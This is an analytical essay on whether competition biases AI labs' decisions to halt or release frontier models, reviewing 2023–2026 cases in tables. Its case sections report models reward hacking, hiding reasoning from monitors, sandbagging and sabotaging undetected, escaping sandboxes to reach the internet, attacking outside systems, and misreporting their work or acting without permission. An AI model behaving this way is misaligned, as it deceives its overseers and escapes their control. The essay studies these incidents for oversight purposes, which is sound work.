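On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. As The Decoder points out, they did not ask for a pause.

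Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Each developer would prefer that everyone slowed down, but one that slows down alone loses customers and talent to the others. Competition may also shift decisions about the most capable models to companies that halt less, because a developer that halts often could fall behind.

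Some signatories said that this pressure weakens safety work. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the day it appeared, when it had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Seventy people had left comments. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competition rewards whoever is "willing to move fastest and accept the most risk". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic had seen competition put pressure on developers to cut corners on safety, although he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. His colleague Grace Atwood complained that safety gets brief, well-meant attention before everyone returns to the race.

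Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, came closest to the strong claim. He felt that competition makes companies minimise their work on catastrophic risks, even though most industry leaders put an uncomfortably high probability on things going terribly wrong. If he is right, those leaders are knowingly taking a risk that worries them. But a leader can believe that the industry as a whole is dangerous and still believe that next month's model is safe.

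A striking number of people who profit from AI development asked for a way to slow it down, but signing the statement required very little of them, and an executive who blames rivals has a convenient excuse for not slowing down alone. The statement also concerns the pace of research across the industry, not the approval of individual models. A company might feel unable to stop training for a year but be quite willing to delay a release for a month.

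Officials who might order a halt can reason the same way about other countries. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States cannot pause because China won't. An oversight body under a government that takes this view would face a version of the pressure it was supposed to correct.

### How sincere reviewers can err in one direction

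Checking unwelcome evidence more harshly, as Moore and colleagues described, can make honest reviewers err mostly in one direction. Suppose a safety test is wrong about one in five dangerous models and one in five safe ones. Reviewers who follow the test will approve 20% of dangerous models and halt 20% of safe ones.

Suppose a safety test wrongly passes 20% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 20% of safe ones. After an alarming result, staff look for a fault in the test and run it again, but nobody repeats a reassuring result. If the two runs are independent and one pass is enough, reviewers will approve 36% of dangerous models and halt only 4% of safe ones. This can happen without anyone lying or approving a model they think is unsafe, and repeating a test before cancelling a launch even seems prudent. In practice, the second run would often repeat the errors of the first, which would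 make the effect smaller, but it would still favour release.

Lack of time makes this kind of checking more likely. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in his comment on "Pacing the Frontier" that safety teams have to "sprint" every few months to prevent new risks. Such a team will tend to spend its time on the results that are holding up the launch.

### What employees told Axios in November 2026

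On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful internal models, which had become difficult or even impossible to control in tests. Some models hid their reasoning or gave misleading versions of it to the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

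Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. This is close to the strong claim, but it concerns the people above the reviewers. OpenAI's executives can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so they could release a dangerous model even if every reviewer had judged it correctly. Several employees also felt that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, which is the weak claim. The two complaints don't fit the same executive very well, because someone who fails to see a danger isn't knowingly accepting it for profit.

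OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed out that the company had delayed a recent model's initial training to improve security. Neither reply directly addresses executives' motives. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the article includes no response from executives to the allegation about profits and does not name the employees who made it. Exame (2026) adds that neither company had announced a general halt. OpenAI had released two GPT-6.2 models for professional use a week earlier, but these were not the unreleased systems that worried the staff.

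The fear about profits was a prediction, since the companies had not yet released the models in question when the article appeared. The article is therefore evidence of a serious disagreement about risk, not evidence that anyone approved a model against their own judgement. The two dozen people who chose to talk to a journalist may also be more worried than their colleagues.

Keeping models internal deserves at least as much suspicion as releasing them, because fewer outsiders would be able to notice a problem. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Business Today reports that researchers also see risks in internal testing and use. A reviewer who proposed internal use as a compromise would avoid most of the dispute over a halt, but deployment would continue inside the company.

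## The case that the structures do not favour continuing

People who reject this view usually agree that AI companies want revenue. Some think an unsafe release would lose a company more money than a delay, so even a developer that cared only about profit would be careful. Others accept that developers usually keep deploying, but argue that an impartial reviewer would often make the same choice. Critics of licensing expect regulators to be biased towards halting, because the public blames them for disasters and rarely notices the benefits they delay.

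If unsafe releases are ruinous, we would expect developers to halt fairly often. But a long run of releases is not a sign of bias if continuing is usually right.

### Why an unsafe release is bad for business

Anthropic has long claimed that safety and profit can go together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that the company set out to show that a developer can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety in what he calls a "race to the top". In 2025 he told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the same qualities are needed to avoid disaster (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025).

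Hiring is part of the mechanism. In a second essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters to recruits.

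A serious failure could also drive away customers. Anthropic's five biggest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can stop spending at any time, according to the Los Angeles Times. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of lawsuits over harm caused by its models. It also warns, in a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, that some of a model's abilities may come to light only after release, and that it might then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense".

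Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This gives each developer a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but it also reduces the benefit of its own caution, since it may suffer for a rival's accident anyway.

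A list of risk factors is weak evidence of what executives believe, because a company selling shares has to warn investors about many things that might go wrong. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, makes a similar point in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Sacrifices are better evidence, and Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

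In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the US government responded by designating the company a supply chain risk (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). The refusal shows that Anthropic will sometimes put a principle before a customer. However, the dispute was about how a customer could use its models, and Anthropic did not have to hold back a model it had spent months building.

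### Harms that a company does not pay for

The commercial argument works best for harms that victims can trace to a particular company and that the company would survive. If a model deletes a customer's files, the customer knows whom to blame, but slow or widespread harms are harder to trace. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the effects of regular use on mental health and cognitive development are not yet fully understood, so people who suffer such effects might never connect them with a particular model.

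Very large harms are also a problem because a company can't lose more than it has. CBS News reports that Anthropic told investors the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In the threshold model, again with invented numbers, suppose that society gains 10 from a release and the company keeps half of that. The company must pay for all the harm it does, but goes bankrupt after losing 50. Rivals gain nothing from a delay.

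| Size of the possible harm | Most the company can lose | Society's halting threshold | Company's halting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 20% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.1% | 9% |

The company is more cautious than society about the smallest harm, because it would pay for all the damage but would keep only half the benefit. If victims could trace such harms to it only half the time, its threshold would rise to 20%, the same as society's. For harms above 100, the company becomes too permissive, because once a catastrophe is large enough to bankrupt it, a tenfold increase in size makes no difference to it.

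Executives would be among the victims of a global catastrophe, so one who was convinced that the next model would probably kill everyone would have a selfish reason to stop it. But an executive is much more likely to face a small and disputed probability, and on selfish grounds a 1% risk may not outweigh a very large fortune.

Legal penalties could also be too small to matter. Google once paid a record civil penalty of $22.5 million over the privacy of people using Apple's Safari browser, according to the Los Angeles Times. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $22.5 million every six hours.

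Customers are an unreliable check on safety because they dislike some safeguards. When Anthropic released new models in September 2026, it advertised that its safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical or biology questions, and said some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity, according to Axios. Those interventions may have been mostly false alarms, in which case removing them was an improvement. But customers, who easily notice when a model refuses a harmless question, have little way to tell whether it would refuse to help a terrorist.

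*Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that competition helps fix faults that make customers angry. If one company finds a way to make its models more trustworthy, the others have to follow. But the essay argues that this doesn't ensure every developer adopts safe enough practices. Anthropic often presents its safety framework as a success for the race to the top, but Meta didn't publish one until 17 months later.

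Even then, Anthropic's example may not have been the cause. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that companies under the same regulatory pressure could arrive at similar frameworks without copying each other. The timing of Meta's framework supports this. Meta and other developers had promised governments that they would publish frameworks by a summit in Paris, and Meta published its own in February 2025, shortly before the summit.

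If the commercial argument applies to catastrophes as well as ordinary faults, developers should sometimes halt because of a forecast, before customers or journalists notice a problem. They should also be at least as ready to delay a model that might help build a weapon as one that embarrasses its users. If the argument applies only to traceable and survivable harms, most halts should follow visible faults or incidents. A halt after a public incident is therefore poor evidence that the argument applies to catastrophes, because even a company that ignored catastrophic risks would have reason to respond to bad publicity.

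Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so their price is a further test. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that the price will react if decisions made for safety hurt profits, and that investors will then put pressure on the company. If investors thought safety was profitable, a well-explained delay should lower the share price less than a serious incident would.

### Why continuing may be the right decision

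A developer that keeps deploying may be right to do so. OpenAI has long argued for gradual release. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman wrote that society would adjust better to a series of increasingly capable systems than to the sudden arrival of a very powerful one. Developers also learn from watching people use their models. For example, OpenAI's testing did not prevent the release of an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but users complained within days.

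Learning from gradual release works only if early mistakes are small and reversible. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o, but it could not recall a virus that someone had built with a model's help. The argument for gradual release is therefore good for a slightly better model whose likely failures are mild, but much weaker for one that might fail catastrophically the first time. Even a slightly more capable model may be much riskier.

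Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, makes a related case for learning by iteration, but about companies' risk-management practices rather than their models. He compares AI with older industries. Nuclear regulators assess a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor's core, and drug regulators generally require studies of a drug's effects on health indicators chosen in advance. AI could cause a much wider range of harms, and some of the worst have no past cases to study. He thinks mature methods could take decades to develop.

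He therefore proposes that companies publish rough commitments early and improve them as they learn. Typically, a company commits to adding certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. He is unconvinced by proposals to delay AI development until risk management matures, or to leave AI unregulated until then. His argument supports acting on incomplete rules, which can mean halting a model. He does not recommend that companies release dangerous models to find out how dangerous they are.

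A halt might also achieve less than it seems to. As Anthropic's spokesperson conceded, a model can be dangerous even if it stays inside the company. If the safeguards for customers are stricter than those for employees, a halt on customer use alone could leave the riskier use in place. But this is at least as good a reason to restrict internal use as to release the model.

### Less careful rivals

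Perhaps the most influential argument for continuing is that a company that pauses alone hands the lead to less careful rivals. Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He wants developers to slow down, but Anthropic won't do so alone, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will admit outside evaluators without waiting for others, but that any broader slowdown must cover the whole industry. Anthropic had already withdrawn its pledge to pause alone.

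OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Whether a pause by one developer backfires depends on whether it changes what a rival does. Suppose a careful developer's model has a 2% chance of causing serious harm and a rival's model has a 5% chance. If the rival will release its model only when the careful developer pauses, the pause raises the risk from 2% to 5%. If the rival will release its model either way, and the two risks are independent, the pause lowers the risk from about 7% to 5%. Companies that argue a lone pause would backfire usually describe the first situation, although the second seems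 at least as common in an industry where several developers release models every few months.

The argument is stronger for long pauses, which could let a reckless developer take the lead for years. A company that is well ahead can delay for a few months without losing its lead. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between Anthropic's founders and its Trust had helped them delay Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, for several months. He added that they felt they were "leading the pack" at the time.

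Staying in front also encourages others to go faster. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's example may lead rivals to adopt better practices, but thinks the company also draws them into a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He doubts that the better practices justify the race, since he considers even Anthropic's own standards inadequate. A company could also set a good example from second place, as he says Amodei admits, so the race to the top doesn't require a developer to release the most capable model.

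### Who should judge the reasons for continuing

The arguments about learning and rivals may be correct even though companies profit from making them, but a developer could make them for almost any model. It can say that it must protect its lead or catch up with rivals, depending on its position. A developer whose reasoning always leads to the profitable answer should not be the only judge of that reasoning.

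Karpf (2026) raises this problem in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares and, in his view, winning the commercial race. His objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because an honest executive is still badly placed to judge whether the world would be worse off if his own company stopped.

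Amodei accepts part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. An outside reviewer would need access to the developer's evidence. OpenAI's promise to confirm that a rival has changed the risks would be more convincing if someone outside OpenAI did the confirming.

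If developers decide on the merits whether to continue, they should sometimes conclude that they ought to halt. A company with a long lead should be more willing to wait than one trying to catch up, and each should strengthen some safeguards and relax others as it learns from its releases. Independent reviewers who see the same evidence should usually agree with its decisions. If companies go ahead whether they are leading or behind, and resist showing anyone else the evidence, their arguments about rivals look more like excuses.

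### Why gatekeepers may refuse too often

The claim that gatekeepers are too cautious comes from criticism of drug regulation. In *Free to Choose* (1980), the economists Milton and Rose Friedman asked readers to imagine an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who must approve or reject a new drug. If the official approves a drug like thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects around 1960, newspapers will report the mistake on their front pages. If the official rejects a drug that would have saved many lives, hardly anyone will know, because the patients who die without it can't tell that it would have saved them.

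The Friedmans concluded that even well-meaning officials would reject or delay many good drugs. The official they describe resembles the overcautious one in the threshold model. Researchers still dispute how far real drug regulators behave this way.

Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two American critics of technology regulation, apply the comparison to AI in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023). They oppose requiring developers to get a government licence before releasing a system, and expect this to hold back useful innovation. The losses could be large if AI is as useful as its developers hope. Amodei believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. A licensing official who delayed such a cure would probably never meet the families affected.

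Yet Amodei tells this story in an essay that calls for slower progress. He wants to delay advances in AI capabilities until safety work catches up, and expects progress to still seem fast. A person can therefore take the harm of delay seriously and still think some halts are worthwhile.

The Friedmans' argument fits a public licensing agency much better than an AI company. An official who delays a model loses no revenue, but a company's reviewers work with people who know what a delay will do to sales. Customers also complain when a company is too cautious, and they can take their business elsewhere. Anthropic's reduction in unnecessary interventions shows how quickly a developer can respond. A licensing agency would have no competitor, so its mistakes could last longer.

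Such an agency might still often hear about the benefits it was withholding, because AI developers have money, lobbyists and a large audience. Leaver's work on utility regulators suggests that a company's complaints can make an official too lenient. The argument also applies only to a limited extent for now in Britain and the United States, where the main AI testing bodies don't license models.

A reviewer who halts many harmless models may still be doing the job properly. If the highest chance of serious harm that society accepts is 1%, an impartial reviewer should halt a model with a 2% chance, even though 98 out of 100 such models would have done no serious harm. The number of harmless models halted therefore doesn't show that reviewers are too cautious. Critics would have to show that reviewers overestimate the risks or halt models whose benefits outweigh their risks.

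The critics' case would be stronger if gatekeepers became stricter after a widely reported disaster, even when it revealed nothing new about the model they were reviewing, and if officials whom the public can identify were stricter than anonymous committees. It would also be stronger if the models that gatekeepers held back turned out to be harmless more often than the official risk estimates implied. Researchers could get some indication of whether a halted model was harmless if a rival released a similar one with similar safeguards.

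## What AI labs did when a model looked unsafe, 2023 to 2026

How developers respond to warnings is better evidence for judging these arguments than what their executives say. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

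### Two early cases at OpenAI

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Some expert testers had said that the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because it did well in standard tests and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. The update flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Complaints spread within days, and on 28 April the company began restoring the earlier version. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI called the decision to launch the wrong call.

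OpenAI could make this mistake without anyone there believing that the update was dangerous. The company had no test that measured flattery, so it had to weigh the testers' vague impression against precise figures showing that users were pleased.

A few months later, in July 2025, OpenAI halted the planned release of an open-weight model, which anyone could have downloaded and run, although there had been no public failure. Sam Altman postponed it indefinitely for more safety tests, having already delayed it by a month. He pointed out that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, as Liberal.gr's *Νέα αναβολή για το μοντέλο GPT-5 με εντολή Άλτμαν* reported.

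OpenAI's staff also tried to make the model dangerous by training it further in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. OpenAI said its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even this version fell short of the "High" level. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already performed nearly as well as this version. The company released the model in August, less than four weeks after the second postponement.

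### Anthropic holds back Mythos

Anthropic's halts in early 2026 came before any public incident, but the company did not describe most of them until 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February, staff training a model called Claude Mythos Preview noticed it writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. These were signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy of the model.

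In April Anthropic froze all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Engineers had been producing environments faster than anyone could check them. During the roughly month-long freeze, staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated those only after fixing them. Meanwhile, the security team was leading a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. About 150 product engineers left their usual work to help, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

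Around the same time, Gizmodo reported that Anthropic said it would not release Mythos publicly because of cybersecurity concerns. No outside harm had prompted the decision, and selected partners could still use the model. Dario Amodei later wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

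### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's next halts came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way of running code, then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI disclosed these measures and its two-week training pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored, and wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

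Astra took no part in the attack, but on 6 August OpenAI staff concluded from tests that they could not rule out that it had a "critical" level of cyber capability. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. However, Anthropic had already withheld Mythos from the public for a similar reason.

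On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, and released the model two days later. By then, OpenAI had evidence that Astra was safer in several ways than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers tried to get round the models' safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and Sol refused 59%. Another test tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a task. Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

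One important result pointed the other way. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and Astra was better than Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

OpenAI disclosed all this in its *Safety overview* (2026) and released Astra anyway. It argued that the worrying behaviour had appeared largely when testers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on test results, and OpenAI had found that the model could hide its abilities in tests.

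The next pause, from 20 September to 1 October, produced unusually clear evidence that it was worthwhile, because it uncovered weaknesses besides the one that had caused it. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to a company statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI added that it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

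On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and more prone to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes the interview, reports that Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI still released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at its developer conference, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*.

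OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. By then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on an independent index, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI cut the price of Astra by 20% two days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

Both new models reached the critical level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI tightened its restrictions on cyber requests. Inc. Russia reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for helping to improve AI. These ratings measure capability, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra had failed because of its behaviour, so a more capable model could still have been safer.

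### Anthropic, Meta and Google

On 14 August Anthropic published a risk report. According to Axios, the company said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. On 31 August it disclosed that, after its models broke into outside systems during tests, it had stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the training pauses gave Anthropic time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

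The two statements are compatible if a "pause" means stopping all work on the most capable models. But the riskier training was probably on hold in mid-August, when Anthropic appeared to be telling the public that it did not need to slow down.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and that Amodei said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continued. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reported that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own staff's use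 of another during testing.

Meta and Google have disclosed less. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by their models during security tests, one disclosed by Meta in August and three by Google in September. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Even if Google delayed any models, it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

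### The decisions compared

The following table includes decisions to continue as well as halts. A dash means that the accounts above do not give the detail.

| Date | Developer | Warning sign | Who decided | What stopped | What went on | How long | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Testers said GPT-4o update felt off | — | Nothing at first; the update after complaints | Previous version | 3 days from release to rollback | — |
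| July 2025 | OpenAI | High-risk areas of open-weight model needed more tests | Altman announced it | Release | Other models | Under 4 weeks | — |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Reward hacking by Mythos Preview | — | Latest part of a training run | Training from earlier copy | — | 3 days of training |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic | Mythos's cyber capabilities | Founders and Trust agreed, according to Gadinis | General release | Use by partners | About 4 months | Part of a several-month lead |
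| April 2026 | Anthropic | Faulty training environments; growing exposure to attack | Security team led the security effort | Changes to environments; most new product features | Existing products | About a month for the freeze | 150 product engineers moved |
| July to August 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face attack | — | Training of models intended for deployment; largest run | Customer services; some research | 2 weeks; largest run until 28 August | Research delays; about 20% extra computing for monitoring |
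| August 2026 | OpenAI | Astra possibly "critical" | — | Release; less secure internal work | Astra work that met the new rules | 27 days until release | — |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Break-ins during tests | — | Cyber evaluations; riskier training | Other work on its most capable models | Several weeks for training | — |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | Astra's reasoning harder to monitor | — | Most users' access to advanced cyber functions | Release | — | Computing for monitoring |
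| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI | Model in training reached the internet | — | Training and evaluation of most capable models | Released models | 11 days | — |
| September 2026 | Meta | Safety and security concerns about Muse | Zuckerberg disclosed it | Release | — | — | — |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra less honest, exceeded its authority | — | Release | GPT-6.1 Sol; use of the same base model | 50 days until GPT-6.2 | — |
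| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 models "critical" in cybersecurity | — | Some cyber requests | Release | — | — |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Safeguards below standard for next model | Amodei announced it | Pretraining; some general releases | Smaller research; existing products | At least 6 weeks | More than 100 staff moved |

The dashes in the fourth column make it hard to judge the internal review bodies, since a company could halt because its reviewers insisted or because its chief executive had already decided to. The Safety Advisory Group's only specific finding in these accounts concerned the open-weight model and favoured release. Researchers' concerns helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, but that does not show that a committee overruled executives who wanted to launch it.

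### Whether halts came before or after harm

The table lists twelve halts, not counting the restricted releases of Astra and GPT-6.2. Three followed complaints or harm outside the company: the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI's summer training pause and Anthropic's pauses in August. OpenAI's September pause followed a breach of its own systems. Meta's delay is hard to classify without knowing when it began. In the other seven cases, the company acted on tests, its own monitoring or a judgement about future risk.

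Anthropic held back Mythos for months because of what others might do with it. That is enough to reject the simplest form of the sceptical view, that developers stop only after a disaster has embarrassed them. It also meets a condition from the commercial argument, that a developer should sometimes act on a forecast of serious harm.

But the halts have been larger since July 2026. Before then, developers had responded to forecasts by postponing releases, correcting training tasks and, in one case, discarding three days of work. No developer in the table had stopped training its leading models for weeks. Since July, OpenAI has stopped training its leading models twice, once for two weeks and once for 11 days, and Anthropic has delayed starting its next model.

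There are at least two explanations for this. Public scrutiny may have made executives willing to accept more expensive halts, or the models may have become dangerous enough to justify them. OpenAI's own explanation combines the two. It wrote in August that the Hugging Face attack and the warning about Astra had together added urgency. The Astra warning would probably have led to some restrictions anyway, because the company's framework required stronger safeguards. It is much less clear whether the warning alone would have led to such a long hold on the largest training run.

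OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra when, in Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic had a clear edge with its newest model, Opus 5.5. This suggests that companies sometimes halt even when they are not comfortably ahead. But the cancellation may have cost OpenAI little, because a model that misleads users about its work would have annoyed paying customers. Altman gave much the same reason. Delaying Mythos was a harder test of a company's willingness to lose money, because many customers would have wanted that model's abilities.

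### Products and unreleased models

Only one of the twelve halts removed a model already in public use, GPT-4o, and its users got the previous version back. The others affected training, evaluations or models not yet on general release. When OpenAI paused training in the summer, its services for customers kept running, as tbreak noted. Anthropic postponed new general releases in November, but it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier.

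It is partly true that the companies halted whatever was easiest to halt. Delaying a model postpones its revenue, whereas withdrawing a popular one would anger customers immediately and could break products that other businesses have built on it.

There was also a good safety reason to stop research first. The summer incidents happened during tests of models running without their usual safeguards. OpenAI retested its earlier safeguards and concluded that the ones on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, shutting down ChatGPT would have done little to prevent another such attack. OpenAI is not an impartial judge of this, but the attack did start in a research environment.

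The companies also gave up some product revenue. Anthropic stopped work on most new features in April, and OpenAI warned Astra's users that safety checks might interrupt legitimate work. Neither company has said how much revenue it lost. The table includes no case of a developer withdrawing an established, profitable model because of a danger that customers had not noticed. Such a case would be the clearest sign that a developer's reviewers could resist commercial pressure.

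### How soon development resumed

All the halts in the table with a known end were over within about four months, most of them within one. GPT-6.1 Astra came closest to a permanent cancellation, but OpenAI hoped to build later models from the same base and released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 22 days after disclosing its August pauses.

A short halt may be long enough. Helen Toner, who had criticised OpenAI's ability to govern itself, called its August pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however many days that takes. In September, OpenAI found and fixed several escape routes in eleven days. A few weeks seem less likely to be enough to establish whether a model's aims are safe, since Anthropic describes that kind of testing as unsettled science.

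The delays were also a bigger competitive setback than they look. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Competition still seems to have limited how long the companies waited. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic should hold back its next Opus or Mythos model until about the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, eight days before GPT-6.2 appeared. Google had begun releasing its Gemini 4 models by then, so Anthropic could argue that a rival had caught up. With three strong developers, one will nearly always be able to make that argument.

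### Why the public record can mislead

Every case in the table became public because a company announced it or because something went wrong. Outsiders would not learn about a warning that executives overruled in private if the model then caused no visible harm, or about a model that a company quietly dropped. The table is therefore not a representative sample of the decisions companies made.

The effect can be large enough to hide whether a company more often halts after a serious warning or overrules it. In a made-up example, two companies each receive 40 serious warnings, and outsiders learn of eight halts and three overruled warnings at each.

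| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings followed by a halt | 10 | 30 |
| Halts that became public | 8 | 8 |
| Warnings overruled | 30 | 10 |
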